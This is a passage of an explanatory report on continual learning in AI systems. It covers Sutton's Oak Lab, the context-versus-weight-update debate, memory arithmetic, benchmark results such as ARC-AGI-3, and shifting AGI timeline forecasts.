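Javed said that developers training a new model could still do as much pretraining on human text as they liked, provided that the model could keep learning afterwards. Sutton was less conciliatory when he spoke to Patel in 2025. He accepted that nothing in principle stops researchers from starting with human knowledge, but said that in practice it had "always turned out to be bad" because they get locked into it.

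Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, game programmer John Carmack's AI company, in July 2026 to found Oak Lab. In his announcement, Sutton wrote that current deep learning needs "not more tweaks, but fundamentally new ideas". The lab's algorithms learn without storing or replaying data, according to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, so they cannot use the usual remedy of mixing in old examples. The lab's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans on 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. Javed said this is impossible with current hardware but could be possible in five to ten years.

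Sutton hopes to have "massively superior" continual learning within a couple of years. Outsiders will struggle to judge his progress before then. Javed expects results to get worse before they get better, so a weak first model would not count against the approach. He also argues that large companies cannot follow because they are tied to products that have to keep improving. That may be true, but it is also a convenient claim for a founder to make to investors.

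David Silver, another former student of Sutton's, worked on the Go-playing program AlphaGo. Fortune (2026) reported that he left Google DeepMind in January to launch his own company, Ineffable Intelligence, and listed it among new labs seeking designs that learn continuously. His move is consistent with a belief that current methods are not enough, but it does not show what he thinks of any of the four proposals.

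### A world too big to learn in advance

Sutton and Javed also make a more general argument that learning can never stop, which they call the big world hypothesis. Javed presented it at a University of Alberta seminar in March 2023. Amii (2023), the Alberta institute that hosts the seminar series, summarises the hypothesis as saying that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent cannot represent the best possible behaviour. One reason is that the world contains other agents, and two equally complex agents cannot hold complete models of each other, let alone of everything else.

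An agent therefore has to rely on approximations, and the best ones depend on its current situation. For example, an AI editor with limited capacity should use more of that capacity for comedy while it works for a comedy channel. When it moves to a news programme, it should learn a different approximation, even if it once knew something about both comedy and news.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) describe a setting in which an agent is constrained whatever its capacity, because it is part of the world it is trying to learn about. Earlier formal versions imposed a limit on the agent from outside, which could be arbitrary. If the new version describes real systems well, no amount of scaling removes the need to adapt, even if a larger model could cover both channels and many more.

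Even so, the hypothesis does not show that a model has to adapt by changing its weights. A context window can also hold an approximation suited to one channel. The big world argument is strong for robots, which can meet far more situations than a text-only model and whose motors wear out, but it is weaker for bookkeeping. Shibhansh Dohare, the lead author of the *Nature* paper, told Transformer that people who post about AI are often "just thinking of LLMs", while many academics are thinking of all AI systems, including robots. He was talking about the general problem and did not judge any of the four proposals.

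Sutton and Javed use the same hypothesis to argue against synthetic data, the artificial examples that AI companies generate because human text is running out. Sutton called relying on it "a big mistake". He argued that a program that generates examples simulates a small world, which will be wrong in ways that matter. An agent cannot learn from it what a particular investor is thinking, or how friction will affect a particular robot. Javed added that somebody has to decide which synthetic data is good. To train a drone to navigate by echolocation, a company would first need experts who understood echolocation well enough to create the right examples.

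Huang objected that some self-driving car companies had trained mainly in simulation, with good results. Javed replied that engineers had presumably had to repeatedly notice where the simulation differed from real roads and fix it. He wants the agent to do that itself, by learning its own simulator from experience and correcting it when it fails. So he accepts training in simulation if the agent built the simulator and can revise it.

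That exception matters for self-editing because a model that writes its own study material is generating synthetic data, but could meet Javed's condition if later experience corrected what it wrote. SEAL does not meet that condition. Fan and colleagues' model came closer by repairing a fault it had found in its own answers, but people had supplied the problems.

### What the critics accept

Patel (2025) replied in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, about a week after his interview. He accepted that Sutton had identified real gaps, including the lack of continual learning and very poor sample efficiency, but rejected the sharp division between imitating people and learning from experience. He argued that predicting the next token is reinforcement learning with one-token episodes, in which the model is rewarded according to how good its guess is. He added that models that had first learned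 from human text could then learn from real tests, such as whether a program works, and that nobody knew how to train them to do that from scratch.

Patel borrowed an analogy from Ilya Sutskever, who had compared human text to fossil fuel. The supply is limited, but civilisation could not have moved from water wheels to solar panels without it. Similarly, AlphaGo started from human games and became better than any human, even though AlphaZero became stronger still without them. Patel therefore expects language models to reach AGI first and then build successors that follow Sutton's vision.

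If that argument holds, Sutton could be right about the best way to learn and still wrong about timelines, because employers would not care whether their AI editor learned that way.

Patel also proposed a way to add continual learning to existing models. Reinforcement learning provides only about one bit of information per attempt, which may run to tens of thousands of tokens, so he suggested using it to teach a model when and how to fine-tune itself. The model would use fine-tuning as a tool whenever a problem did not fit in its context window. SEAL does something close to this, although Patel did not name it. He called himself "genuinely agnostic" about such methods but would not be surprised if they basically replicated continual learning. Four months earlier he had seen no obvious way to add continual learning to these models, so he had softened his fourth premise considerably.

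Mowshowitz was less patient with Sutton. He thought a design that learned continually from the real world might well turn out better, but he considered Sutton's descriptions of language models deeply confused. His answer to Patel's saxophone example also applies here. A system can learn while the model inside it stays the same, if its notes, tools and well-chosen examples improve from week to week. Sutton would presumably answer that such a system still cannot form new concepts. Neither has proposed a test that would settle the question.

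In May 2026, the AI researcher Andrew Lampinen published the most detailed challenge to the research behind Sutton's position, *What are the real problems of continual learning?* Lampinen argues that the field focused on the wrong problems, forgetting and loss of plasticity, partly because it studied small networks. In larger models, new learning disrupts existing knowledge less, and pretraining helps more. Developers already train language models in several very different stages, which would not work if each stage wiped out the one before. Even when a network seems to have forgotten a task, much of the knowledge often survives, and retraining the output layers can recover it.

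This weakens the case for starting from scratch but does not settle it. Transformer mentions some evidence that larger language models may forget more, and O'Neill's account of repeated small updates suggests that forgetting remains a practical problem. A few big training stages are also quite different from thousands of small lessons from one employer. Lampinen cites researchers who think that plasticity loss comes from artificially abrupt switches between tasks. The walking robot is a counterexample, since it stopped learning on a floor that never changed. Lampinen also points out that common techniques reduce the loss, including weight decay, which works much like the L2 regularisation that helped in the *Nature* experiments. He also lists layer normalisation, but Dohare and colleagues found that normalisation made the loss worse in their tests, so its effect may depend on the type of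 normalisation and the network.

Lampinen thinks the real gap is cumulative learning, in which each lesson makes the next one easier. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts picks up the next one faster and may understand the old ones better as a result. Language models have trained on a huge number of tasks, yet they do not learn a new field as efficiently as that experience should allow. He sees two ways forward. One combines existing pieces: models write notes and inferences, retrieve them when needed, and train on them later. The other removes the hard boundary between learning in context and learning in the weights, so several kinds of learning work together at every timescale. The first resembles self-editing and the second nested learning, though he names neither in the essay. He leaves open whether the existing pieces will be enough.

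Although they start from different points, he and Sutton both think keeping old knowledge is only part of the problem. Sutton's new concepts are one way earlier lessons could speed up later ones. The main experiments on the four proposals mostly measured how much a model learned and how much it kept. For the editor, a better test would be whether it learned its second channel faster than its first.

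## The view that models need not change their weights

Sutton thinks partial updates change too little of a model. Others think an AI could learn on the job without changing any of its weights. On this view, longer contexts, written notes, retrieved files and a new model every few months would together be enough, so all four proposals could fail without delaying automation.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as learning. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that classical research assumed a system's abilities are stored in its weights. The survey also counts abilities stored in the harness, the software around a model that decides what it reads and remembers. By that definition, an AI video editor has learned if its notes and tools have improved. Patel's 2032 test also allows for this, because it doesn't specify where the editor's understanding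 must be stored, but he argued that notes could never produce that understanding.

### Context, notes and newer models

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert replied to Patel in his newsletter, *Interconnects*, in August 2025. He called continual learning "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". He argued that models already pick up subtle context very quickly, but almost nobody gives them enough of it. He knew of no one who had put all the relevant context of their job into a form that a model could easily read. Even he had never tried giving a model everything he had published in *Interconnects*, though by GPT-5 Pro's estimate it came to only about 500,000 tokens and would have fit into an existing model's context window.

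Lambert expected a system built from several models, each retrieving what it needed from a user's files, messages and past sessions, and reasoning over it at length before answering. He thought the tools for managing this context would improve in 2026, and that by 2027 the result might feel like rapid adaptation. He also rejected Patel's comparison with a human employee. He thought AI developers should stop trying to reproduce one, just as aircraft engineers stopped trying to build a bird long ago. In his view, systems built on language models would "of course" learn continually, even though the models themselves would not do so in the way people do.

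He conceded that this kind of learning might not produce what AI leaders call superintelligence, because tasks such as novel biological research require behaviour that a model has to learn from scratch. But he claimed that many jobs require learning without requiring frontier-level intelligence. He was judging the general problem and did not mention any of the four proposals.

In the thezvi post, Mowshowitz reached a similar conclusion by pointing to the enormous resources employers put into training people, some of whom don't pay for themselves for years. An American doctor needs a degree, four years of medical school and then a subsidised residency. Patel had spent about a hundred hours on his tools, and Mowshowitz considered that sensible for him but tiny compared with what a firm could do. It could write special-purpose software, split a job among several copies of a model with different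 instructions, and train the copies to pass anything unfamiliar to a supervisor.

Mowshowitz had a simple remedy for Patel's complaint that Claude Code had undone an optimisation. The reason for the optimisation could have gone into a comment in the code, as human programmers do for one another, and the model would have seen it whenever it considered a change. He admitted that he didn't know whether this worked yet. The example favours his view because code has an obvious place for such a comment, whereas a rough cut of a podcast has no equivalent unless somebody builds one.

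A developer that releases a new model every few months can include recent events and correct the faults that users complained about, so the product learns even though each version is frozen. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Kokotajlo said that in *AI 2027* developers shorten this interval, adding a round of fine-tuning every week and eventually every day. At that pace, there is little difference between replacing a model and updating it. But new releases, like Cursor's updates, give every customer the same model, so an AI editor would still have to rely on context and notes for what a particular host finds funny.

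### How attention resembles a weight update

A simplified form of attention gives exactly the same answer as a gradient step, which is a mathematical reason to think that context could replace some training. Attention works much like the lookup in a memory layer, except that the keys and values come from earlier tokens in the current text and the model uses all of them.

Suppose a text contains two examples of a rule, 2 → 3 and 1 → 1.5, followed by the input 3. The rule is to multiply by 1.5, so the right output is 4.5.

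- **With a weight update:** the model starts with a weight of 0 and takes one step of size 0.1 on the two squared errors together. The gradient is −2 × (2 × 3 + 1 × 1.5) = −15, so the new weight is 1.5. The model predicts 3 × 1.5 = 4.5.
- **With attention:** the inputs 2 and 1 are the keys, the answers 3 and 1.5 are the values, and the new input, 3, is the query. Multiplying the query by each key gives matches of 6 and 3. Multiplying these by their values gives 18 and 4.5, which add up to 22.5. With a fixed scale of 0.2, the output is 4.5.

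The two methods give the same output for any new input because they do the same multiplications in a different order. Attention has in effect trained a small model on the two examples and used it, without changing any stored weights. This helps explain how an editor can stop using jump cuts after one instruction.

The equality is only approximate for ordinary attention, which rescales the matches so that they add up to one. Each layer can also do only about one such step, which later layers can build on. However long the text is, a model with 80 layers can therefore do only about 80 steps in sequence before it produces its next token, while training can take millions.

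The two approaches also differ in memory. In the example, the updated model could discard both data points and keep only the number 1.5. Ordinary attention has to keep every key and value, because how much each one counts depends on the next query. McDermott, Heath and Parhi (2026), in *Lifelong In-Context Learning with Transformers Requires Parametric Forms of Attention*, accept the case for context and call lifelong in-context learning a practical solution for AI agents. But they argue that a model on fixed hardware can understand a lifetime of context only if attention takes a parametric form, which removes the need for a growing store of past tokens. Their proposal is therefore close to test-time training.

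### Byrnes's Atari example

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, set out the main theoretical objection to the context view in 2026. He thinks people in the debate treat continual learning as a problem of losing track of information, when the harder problem is building new knowledge. He argues that no set of notes given to a 15-year-old could replace the twenty years it takes to become a world expert.

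Byrnes's central example is a deep Q network learning to play the Atari game Breakout. The network starts with random weights and changes them based on the results of its moves. Over a million rounds, it goes from playing badly to playing well. Byrnes then imagines a transformer (the design behind today's language models) trained on this whole process to predict the network's next move. The developers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play.

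The transformer may imitate the agent well at any stage that it saw. Byrnes asks whether it would also keep improving over the next ten million moves, as the agent would, until it was playing in ways that the agent had never shown it. He thinks it would not, for the following reasons:

1. The agent improves because a learning rule changes its weights, and each change builds on the ones before it.
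2. To keep improving in the same way, the frozen transformer would have to simulate that rule, and the agent's changing weights, using only its temporary internal calculations.
3. An ideal learner with unlimited computing power could do this, because it could consider every possible program, including the agent's own learning algorithm.
4. A real transformer can only become whichever transformer best fits the moves it saw. Nothing makes that transformer a working copy of a different learning algorithm that runs for millions of steps.
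5. In practice, the only way to find out where millions of updates lead is to carry them out. A system that does so is learning through its weights, not imitating a learner.

Byrnes thinks a language model could imitate a person as they are today, or as they would be after a month of studying a branch of mathematics that appears in the model's training data. But he does not think it could imitate human learning well enough to spend years building a field that is absent from that data. He accepts that in-context learning can reproduce a small number of weight updates, but not a long sequence of them.

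One reply is that a language model can get past the limit set by its number of layers by writing down a conclusion, reading it back and reasoning further. Byrnes responds by imagining a model trained on data with all trace of linear algebra removed, then given linear algebra textbooks. The model would have to understand matrices before it could make sense of a sentence about eigenvectors, but its weights would be the same on the thousandth reading as on the first. Its own notes would be as unintelligible to it as the textbooks, because whatever understanding produced them would not have lasted.

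That last step is the weakest part of the argument. A model could write an explanation suited to its current abilities, try several versions, and identify which ones helped. Reinforcement learning could reward it for doing this well. The process might be very inefficient, but people also took a long time to invent linear algebra. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail the experiment and says nobody has tried it.

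Mathematical results from 2026 show how much models can do with the concepts they already have. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the newer model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. These results show that frozen models can make discoveries. They do not directly test Byrnes's claim, which is about building whole new bodies of concepts on top of one another, because a problem stated in familiar terms can be solved without doing that.

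The argument also has less force for the jobs Patel had in mind. An AI editor needs to learn a host's tastes, but it already has the concepts of a joke, a pause and an awkward silence. Few white-collar jobs require employees to invent a field. Byrnes presents his point as narrow and says he is not concluding that language models cannot reach superintelligence. He also does not endorse any of the four proposals. He expects that someone will eventually invent real continual learning, and that it will look like an algorithm that changes weights.

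### What 35 million to one means

Patel's objection is more practical. In his June 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast essay, he argues that what a model builds up in context takes far too much memory. His example is Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights, which stores 320 KB for each token in its context but only 0.075 bits for each token of its training data. He is replying to two arguments for the other side. One is that models learn very inefficiently in training, but that training happens once and serves billions of sessions. The other is that a large enough context window might hold the first six months of a job.

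The ratio can be checked in five steps:

1. For each token in context, each of the model's 80 layers stores a key and a value made up of 1,024 numbers each. At two bytes per number, that is 80 × 2 × 1,024 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or 320 KB.
2. A byte is eight bits, so this is about 2.62 million bits.
3. The model has 70 billion weights of 16 bits each, or 1.12 trillion bits in total.
4. Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens, and 1.12 ÷ 15 is about 0.075 bits per token.
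5. Dividing 2.62 million by 0.075 gives about 35 million.

Patel's arithmetic is right. Each customer's context would have to be stored separately, and it would outgrow the model's 140 gigabytes of weights after about 427,000 tokens. If a person takes in five or six million tokens of language in six months, as Patel's estimate for childhood implies, storing that much context would take about 1.8 terabytes, nearly 13 times the size of the model. Video would take even more space. Patel puts an hour of it at around a million tokens, so 26 weekly one-hour episodes would need about 8.5 terabytes, not counting unused footage.

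But the ratio does not mean that a model learns 35 million times as much from a token in context. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits can identify any one of them. The model can recalculate the rest of the 2.62 million bits from the text and its weights. The owner could delete all 1.8 terabytes and keep only the text, about 12 megabytes. The extra storage is needed only to keep all of the text ready for use at once.

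The training figure is an average, so it would have halved if Meta had trained the same model on twice as much text, even if the model had ended up knowing more. It also isn't a limit on how much a model can learn from one new lesson. Song and colleagues got a small model to learn most of its access codes by training it repeatedly on a single sentence, although this ruined its other answers.

So the calculation is strong evidence against keeping every working day in the context window of a model like Llama 3. It is much weaker evidence against Lambert's system, which would search a large store and load only what it needed. Designers can also shrink the stored context, and Patel himself mentions ways to do this. Search would still work poorly for the kind of knowledge that Engram's founders stress, which no single document contains.

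Patel's second argument, which does not depend on the price of memory, is that people learn well partly because they compress what they experience, keeping intuitions and losing the exact words. He mentions people who can recall random tables of numbers years later but struggle with abstractions and metaphors. On this account, a perfect record of six months could hinder learning. The comparison with unusual human memories is weak evidence at most, but test-time training and nested learning are attempts to compress experience.

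### Eight methods on the same tasks

Researchers usually test notes and weight updates separately, on tasks chosen to suit each. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), from the University of California, Berkeley, and elsewhere, compares the two directly. In most of the experiments, a Qwen model with 8 billion weights went through a series of stages. After each stage, the researchers tested it on every stage to see whether it had forgotten earlier lessons and whether those lessons helped with stages it had not reached yet.

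They tried eight methods. Two leave the weights unchanged. GEPA rewrites the model's standing instructions, and ACE maintains a playbook of advice that it edits piece by piece. Four train the weights, including ordinary fine-tuning, a reinforcement-learning method called GRPO, and SDFT, which pulls the model towards its own earlier answers as it learns. The last two, Cartridges and In-Place Test-Time Training, compress context. The table shows the main results for all but the compression methods.

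| What changed between stages | Instructions and playbooks | Training the weights |
|---|---|---|
| The subject: using tools, then finance, then biology | GEPA gained almost 40% on finance, then lost nearly all of it during biology | SDFT finished at or above its starting score in all three |
| Facts in Wikipedia, over three monthly updates | GEPA learned the most new facts but forgot some unchanged ones | GRPO learned some new facts without that trade-off; SDFT lost about half its score on unchanged facts |
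| Company filings from 2015 to 2020, used to predict share prices | Both got worse at predicting later years | SDFT reached about 62% on later years; GRPO got worse |
| Email tasks in which each step depends on the last | ACE raised success on three-step tasks from 32.4% to 46.5% | Fine-tuning raised it from 0% to 40.0% |

The researchers conclude that written instructions alone are not enough in most of these settings and that the results call "for actual learning". They found that no single method handled every kind of change. SDFT held on to its old answers, which helped when the subject changed. With the Wikipedia facts, however, it damaged some that should have stayed the same. The researchers call a failure to revise outdated beliefs "catastrophic memorizing". An example would be a model that still gives a shop's refund period as 30 days after it has changed to 14.

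This result modestly supports Byrnes and Patel. The model was small and ran with its reasoning mode turned off, whereas Lambert's argument depends on strong reasoning models. GEPA and ACE also carried forward only one set of instructions or one playbook, which the model had to keep rewriting. A person who had to erase notes on old jobs to make room for new ones would also forget things. Lambert proposed searching a large archive, which the study did not test. Song and colleagues did test search, on simpler questions, and it easily beat weight updates.

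The share-price score for later years is based on fewer years as training moves towards 2020, so the last percentages are less reliable than they appear. In the email tasks, the playbook guided a model with 32 billion weights, while fine-tuning trained the one with 8 billion on successful examples from a stronger agent. Both methods helped, but because the models differed, it is unclear from the figures which helped more.

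The researchers tested only one of the four 2025 proposals, In-Place Test-Time Training, and it performed poorly, scoring close to the untrained model throughout. They included it as a reference point and reset it after every input, as its designers intended, so the result is little evidence of what would happen if the updates lasted.

### What GPT-6 Astra learned within a game

The best evidence that models can rely on context instead of changing their weights comes from much larger models. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things. The score compares the number of actions a player needs with the number people need, so it roughly measures how efficiently the player learns from experience.

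ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two harnesses. In the standard one, the model carries forward whatever visible notes it writes. The other also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets too long. ARC Prize ran the model at several levels of reasoning effort, which set how much it reasons before acting.

| Reasoning effort | Visible notes only | Reasoning state kept |
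|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The weights were the same in both columns. At maximum effort with its reasoning kept, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. By this measure, a frozen model can learn an unfamiliar game more efficiently than a typical person. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead of AI in that kind of efficiency.

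OpenAI had already reported the same effect in a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in July 2026. The same two changes raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Much of the model's apparent inability to learn came from the official harness, which had discarded its private reasoning after every action, so it had to work out the game again each time from a list of moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the history once it passed 175,000 characters.

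This supports Lambert's claim that better systems can supply what looks like a missing ability. But the gap between the two columns also supports Patel's complaint that notes lose something a session contains. Astra wrote excellent notes, in a compact algebraic shorthand it made up for each game, but its best score was still 37 points lower when it had only those notes. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of notes perfectly, because the second harness also changes how the history is stored. Still, it suggests that even a very capable model cannot write down everything useful it has worked out.

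In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code. For one maze game, Astra wrote a navigation program, then added others for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols. Such programs keep a skill outside the weights, as Mowshowitz had suggested, though a skill like comic timing is harder to save and reuse this way than maze solving.

### From ten minutes to six months

People who took ARC Prize's test attempted about nine games in 90 minutes, so the learning that Astra matched takes a person around ten minutes, while Patel's editor has six months to learn. ARC Prize also cautions against treating the score as proof of AGI, partly because the games have fixed rules and a definite end. The editor, by contrast, works for a channel whose audience changes and whose owner may change his mind.

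Learning over months poses problems that barely arise in one game. A model has to decide which of a thousand past remarks apply today. *When Memories Get Good*, an optimistic essay about memory systems, reports that models have tended to bring up saved notes where they don't belong. Its writer found that Kimi K2.5, a recent model, always mentioned an irrelevant note about apples, while Claude ignored it. The writer expects steady improvement to make this kind of memory quite useful during 2026 and 2027. That seems likely for facts and explicit preferences.

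With longer context windows, fewer of these decisions would depend on the notes. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates that context lengths have been growing thirtyfold a year and that models are getting much better at using them. It also warns that very long contexts could be too slow or expensive without large improvements in hardware and algorithms. The longest commercially available windows have grown more slowly lately. Lambert described windows of at least one million tokens in August 2025, and by early 2026 the usual maximum was one to two million. Thirtyfold annual growth would have made them about five times longer in that time.

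A long context window is also of little use if the model handles it badly. Amodei told Patel that performance may suffer when a developer trains a model on short contexts and then offers long ones. Patel took this as a hint that skills learned on short tasks may not carry over to long ones, though he admitted that he might be reading too much into the remark. Astra's results make the worry less serious for tasks that last minutes or hours, but they don't settle it for a project that lasts half a year.

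The two sides may end up closer than their arguments suggest. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes current models as having superhuman memory in both their weights and their context, but no pathway between the two. Patel favours building one through on-policy self-distillation, which starts with context. A model works through a long session and learns what it can. Training then pushes a copy without that context to match the experienced model's predictions on real tasks. The copy learns what mattered for the work without memorising the transcript, and nobody has to write out the correct answers.

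This would be consolidation, in which the weights are trained on what the model learned in context. Every improvement in context that Lambert hoped for would also improve what the weights could learn. The method would still need a way to tell good sessions from bad ones, and Patel suggests that the user give a thumbs up or down at the end of the week.

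## How far the proposals moved forecasts

Many people who argue about AI timelines changed their forecasts between June 2025 and December 2026, and most explained why. They rarely mentioned the four proposals and mostly cited how fast AI had improved at programming, mathematics and AI research itself. To check whether a forecast depends on the proposals, readers can ask whether its date would change if all four failed.

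### Two replies to Patel's essay

Daniel Kokotajlo's date would hardly have moved. Replying under the Dwarkesh Podcast essay in June 2025, he gave even odds that AI would learn flexibly on the job by the end of 2028, about four years earlier than Patel. He thought this was their only serious disagreement, and he argued for his date in three steps:

1. By early 2028, AI reaches the "superhuman coder" milestone from *AI 2027*, which he thought roughly matched Patel's milestone of an AI that does the taxes.
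2. Superhuman coders speed up the search for better algorithms. AI then automates the rest of AI research, which speeds up the search again.
3. Inventions that seem to belong in 2032, such as learning on the job, therefore arrive later in 2028.

The argument doesn't depend on knowing what the invention will be, because automated researchers could look for something else if nested learning and the other proposals failed. But if AI stopped improving at programming, the forecast date would lose its main support.

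Ryan Greenblatt's forecast was closer to Patel's. He put the median date for "things going crazy" at roughly 2032, but he expected AI to automate AI research fully before it learned on the job as efficiently as the best humans. He calculated that a human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and he expected developers to use 10²⁷ for a single training run soon, more than 3,000 times as many. With that much computation, a model that learned as efficiently as a person and needed no more computation than a brain would become vastly superhuman almost at once. He concluded that early systems will probably learn less efficiently than people or need much more computation to match them.

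Greenblatt also thought better continual learning might well develop from in-context learning. One possible route was to let models reason in internal numbers instead of words, though he warned that this would greatly increase the risk of misaligned AI. He did not name any of the four proposals.

### A forecast that follows the coding trend

Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, publish their reasons for revising their forecasts, so outsiders can check whether continual learning played a part. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. An AI company with an automated coder would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

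They gave four reasons, none of which concerned learning after release. Three concerned the length of programming tasks that models can complete, as measured by METR, an independent evaluation organisation. Kokotajlo now thought this length was doubling every 4 months, instead of every 5.5 months as he had previously assumed. The fourth was that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had impressed him enough to lower the standard he thought an automated coder would have to meet.

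In June 2025 he had expected a similar milestone in early 2028, so his forecast had moved more than a year later before it moved earlier again. It moved later during the months when researchers published much of the work on the four proposals. The two milestones are defined slightly differently, and the April update does not explain why his forecast first moved later, but the papers cannot have moved it earlier by much. In August, the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made the dates slightly earlier and added two new kinds of evidence: how much AI speeds up programmers, and how much AI companies earn.

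The largest revision came in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from this that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given this less than a 4% chance. All the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher", good enough to replace a company's entire human research staff, in 2027. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

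That last forecast covers Patel's video editor, so it implies that by then AI will either learn on the job or be able to do the job without learning. The forecasters name the METR report as their biggest single source of evidence, and it concerns the pace of research, not memory. They may rely on it partly because programming ability has a trend they can extend. Anyone who predicts when continual learning will be solved is trying to predict a scientific breakthrough, as a commenter on one Dwarkesh Podcast essay objected.

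Others drew weaker conclusions from the same evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He added that many people were only now making changes they should have made months earlier. In late November, Kokotajlo discussed the question with the researcher Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that they differed mainly on whether an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at around 20%, and Kokotajlo put it at more than 50%.

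### How Patel came to expect superintelligence by 2030

Patel's 2025 forecast depended on computing power as well as on learning. The computation used to train leading models was growing more than fourfold each year, and he did not think that growth could continue beyond 2030. After that, progress would have to come mostly from better algorithms. He therefore thought AGI would probably arrive either this decade or much later.

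Over the next six months, Patel became no more optimistic about how models learn. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025), he noted that people can learn to operate existing robots remotely with very little training. If AI learned as people do, he argued, robots would already be largely useful, and companies would not need to visit a thousand homes to teach them to pick up dishes. He also quoted Beren Millidge, who had moved slightly towards longer timelines because leading models still needed so many examples prepared by experts. Patel expected AGI within the next decade or two.

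Patel was still sceptical in June 2026. In *The sample efficiency black hole* (Patel, 2026), he doubted that developers had made models much more sample-efficient in training over the previous few years. He suspected that they had mainly broadened and improved the training data.

By November Patel had changed his mind about timelines. He wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but he now thought AI might match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or even a couple of months, and surpass the best experts in every field by 2030. The advances in mathematics and signs that AI was speeding up its own development had persuaded him. At OpenAI, for example, the tenth of researchers who used AI most went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day to more than $7,000 in one summer.

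This is close to the argument Kokotajlo had made to Patel 17 months earlier. Replying to critics later that month, Patel still described GPT-6 as a narrow intelligence and maintained that poor learning makes models less productive. But he thought AI researchers could make as much progress in a single year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6, and that more general systems would follow. His forecast no longer depends on anyone solving continual learning before research accelerates, because faster research could produce the solution.

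### Moving a week's work into the weights

Patel doubted that a new kind of layer would be enough. In June 2026, he wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that there were already many working ideas for storing what a model learns in a session. He suspected that the harder problem was the loss function, the rule that defines what an update should improve. For example, a model working as an editor needs to learn which few of last week's messages mattered, and training it to predict every word of them is a poor way to teach that.

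He offered some evidence on architecture in November. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, had compared training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. This supports his general suspicion, but the comparison measured ordinary training, so it doesn't show how much a design such as Hope could help a model learn after release.

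He favours a loss function from on-policy self-distillation, with the experienced editor as the teacher and the copy without its context as the student. As the student attempts a new cut, the software compares its probabilities at every token with the teacher's, and training reduces the difference.

Suppose the video contains a long pause. The student gives a 30% chance to keeping it and 70% to cutting it, while the teacher gives 80% and 20%. One common measure of the difference multiplies each of the student's probabilities by the logarithm of its ratio to the teacher's:

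*0.3 × log(0.3 ÷ 0.8) + 0.7 × log(0.7 ÷ 0.2) = −0.294 + 0.877 = 0.583*

If training moves the student to 60% and 40%, the difference falls to about 0.10. Ordinary reinforcement learning might give one reward for the whole video, whereas self-distillation gives a correction at every token without anyone having to score the result. But the student can only learn what the teacher understood, so if the experienced editor has misread the owner's taste, the update makes that mistake permanent.

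Patel also says that once the student makes an error, the rest of its attempt follows from that error, and the teacher's advice is of little use because the teacher would never have got into that situation. One proposed fix is to have the teacher rewrite the attempt from the error onwards.

Patel's more speculative idea is "dreaming", in which a model builds a simulation of its work and practises there. He cites EfficientZero, a game-playing program that would probably beat a human novice at an Atari game after both had played for two hours. It does this by playing dozens of imagined steps for every real one. A model working as an editor would have to simulate an audience, which is much harder than simulating an Atari game, and Sutton's objection that simulated worlds are wrong in ways that matter would apply. Patel says dreaming could also be called "test-time training", but he is again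 using the term loosely, and his remark is not a judgement of the method that Tandon and colleagues developed.

He used these pieces to sketch how continual learning might look at the end of 2027. Reinforcement learning first makes an agent competent enough to use in real workplaces. The agent then works with a user for a full week in one context. If the user approves of the result, self-distillation, dreaming or some unknown method moves what the agent learned into the base model. After each round, the agent can do slightly different work and learn more from it. Eventually, most improvement comes from use after release.

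Developers have a strong reason to try building models that keep learning after release. Patel estimates that they use 30–50% of their computation to run models for customers, and that almost none of this work improves the models. But he presented the sketch as a possibility, not as a new 50/50 forecast to replace 2032.

### Three researchers in September 2026

Three months later, Patel raised continual learning with Beren Millidge, Charlie O'Neill of Baseten, and John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines and a co-founder of OpenAI. Patel favoured self-distillation, which he had expected to change a model only as much as necessary and so protect its old skills. But O'Neill said that two methods cause catastrophic forgetting after hundreds of small updates. According to 张, one of them was on-policy distillation, the family to which self-distillation belongs. O'Neill's experience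 may not apply to every variant, but it concerns small, repeated updates for one company, the kind an AI editor would need.

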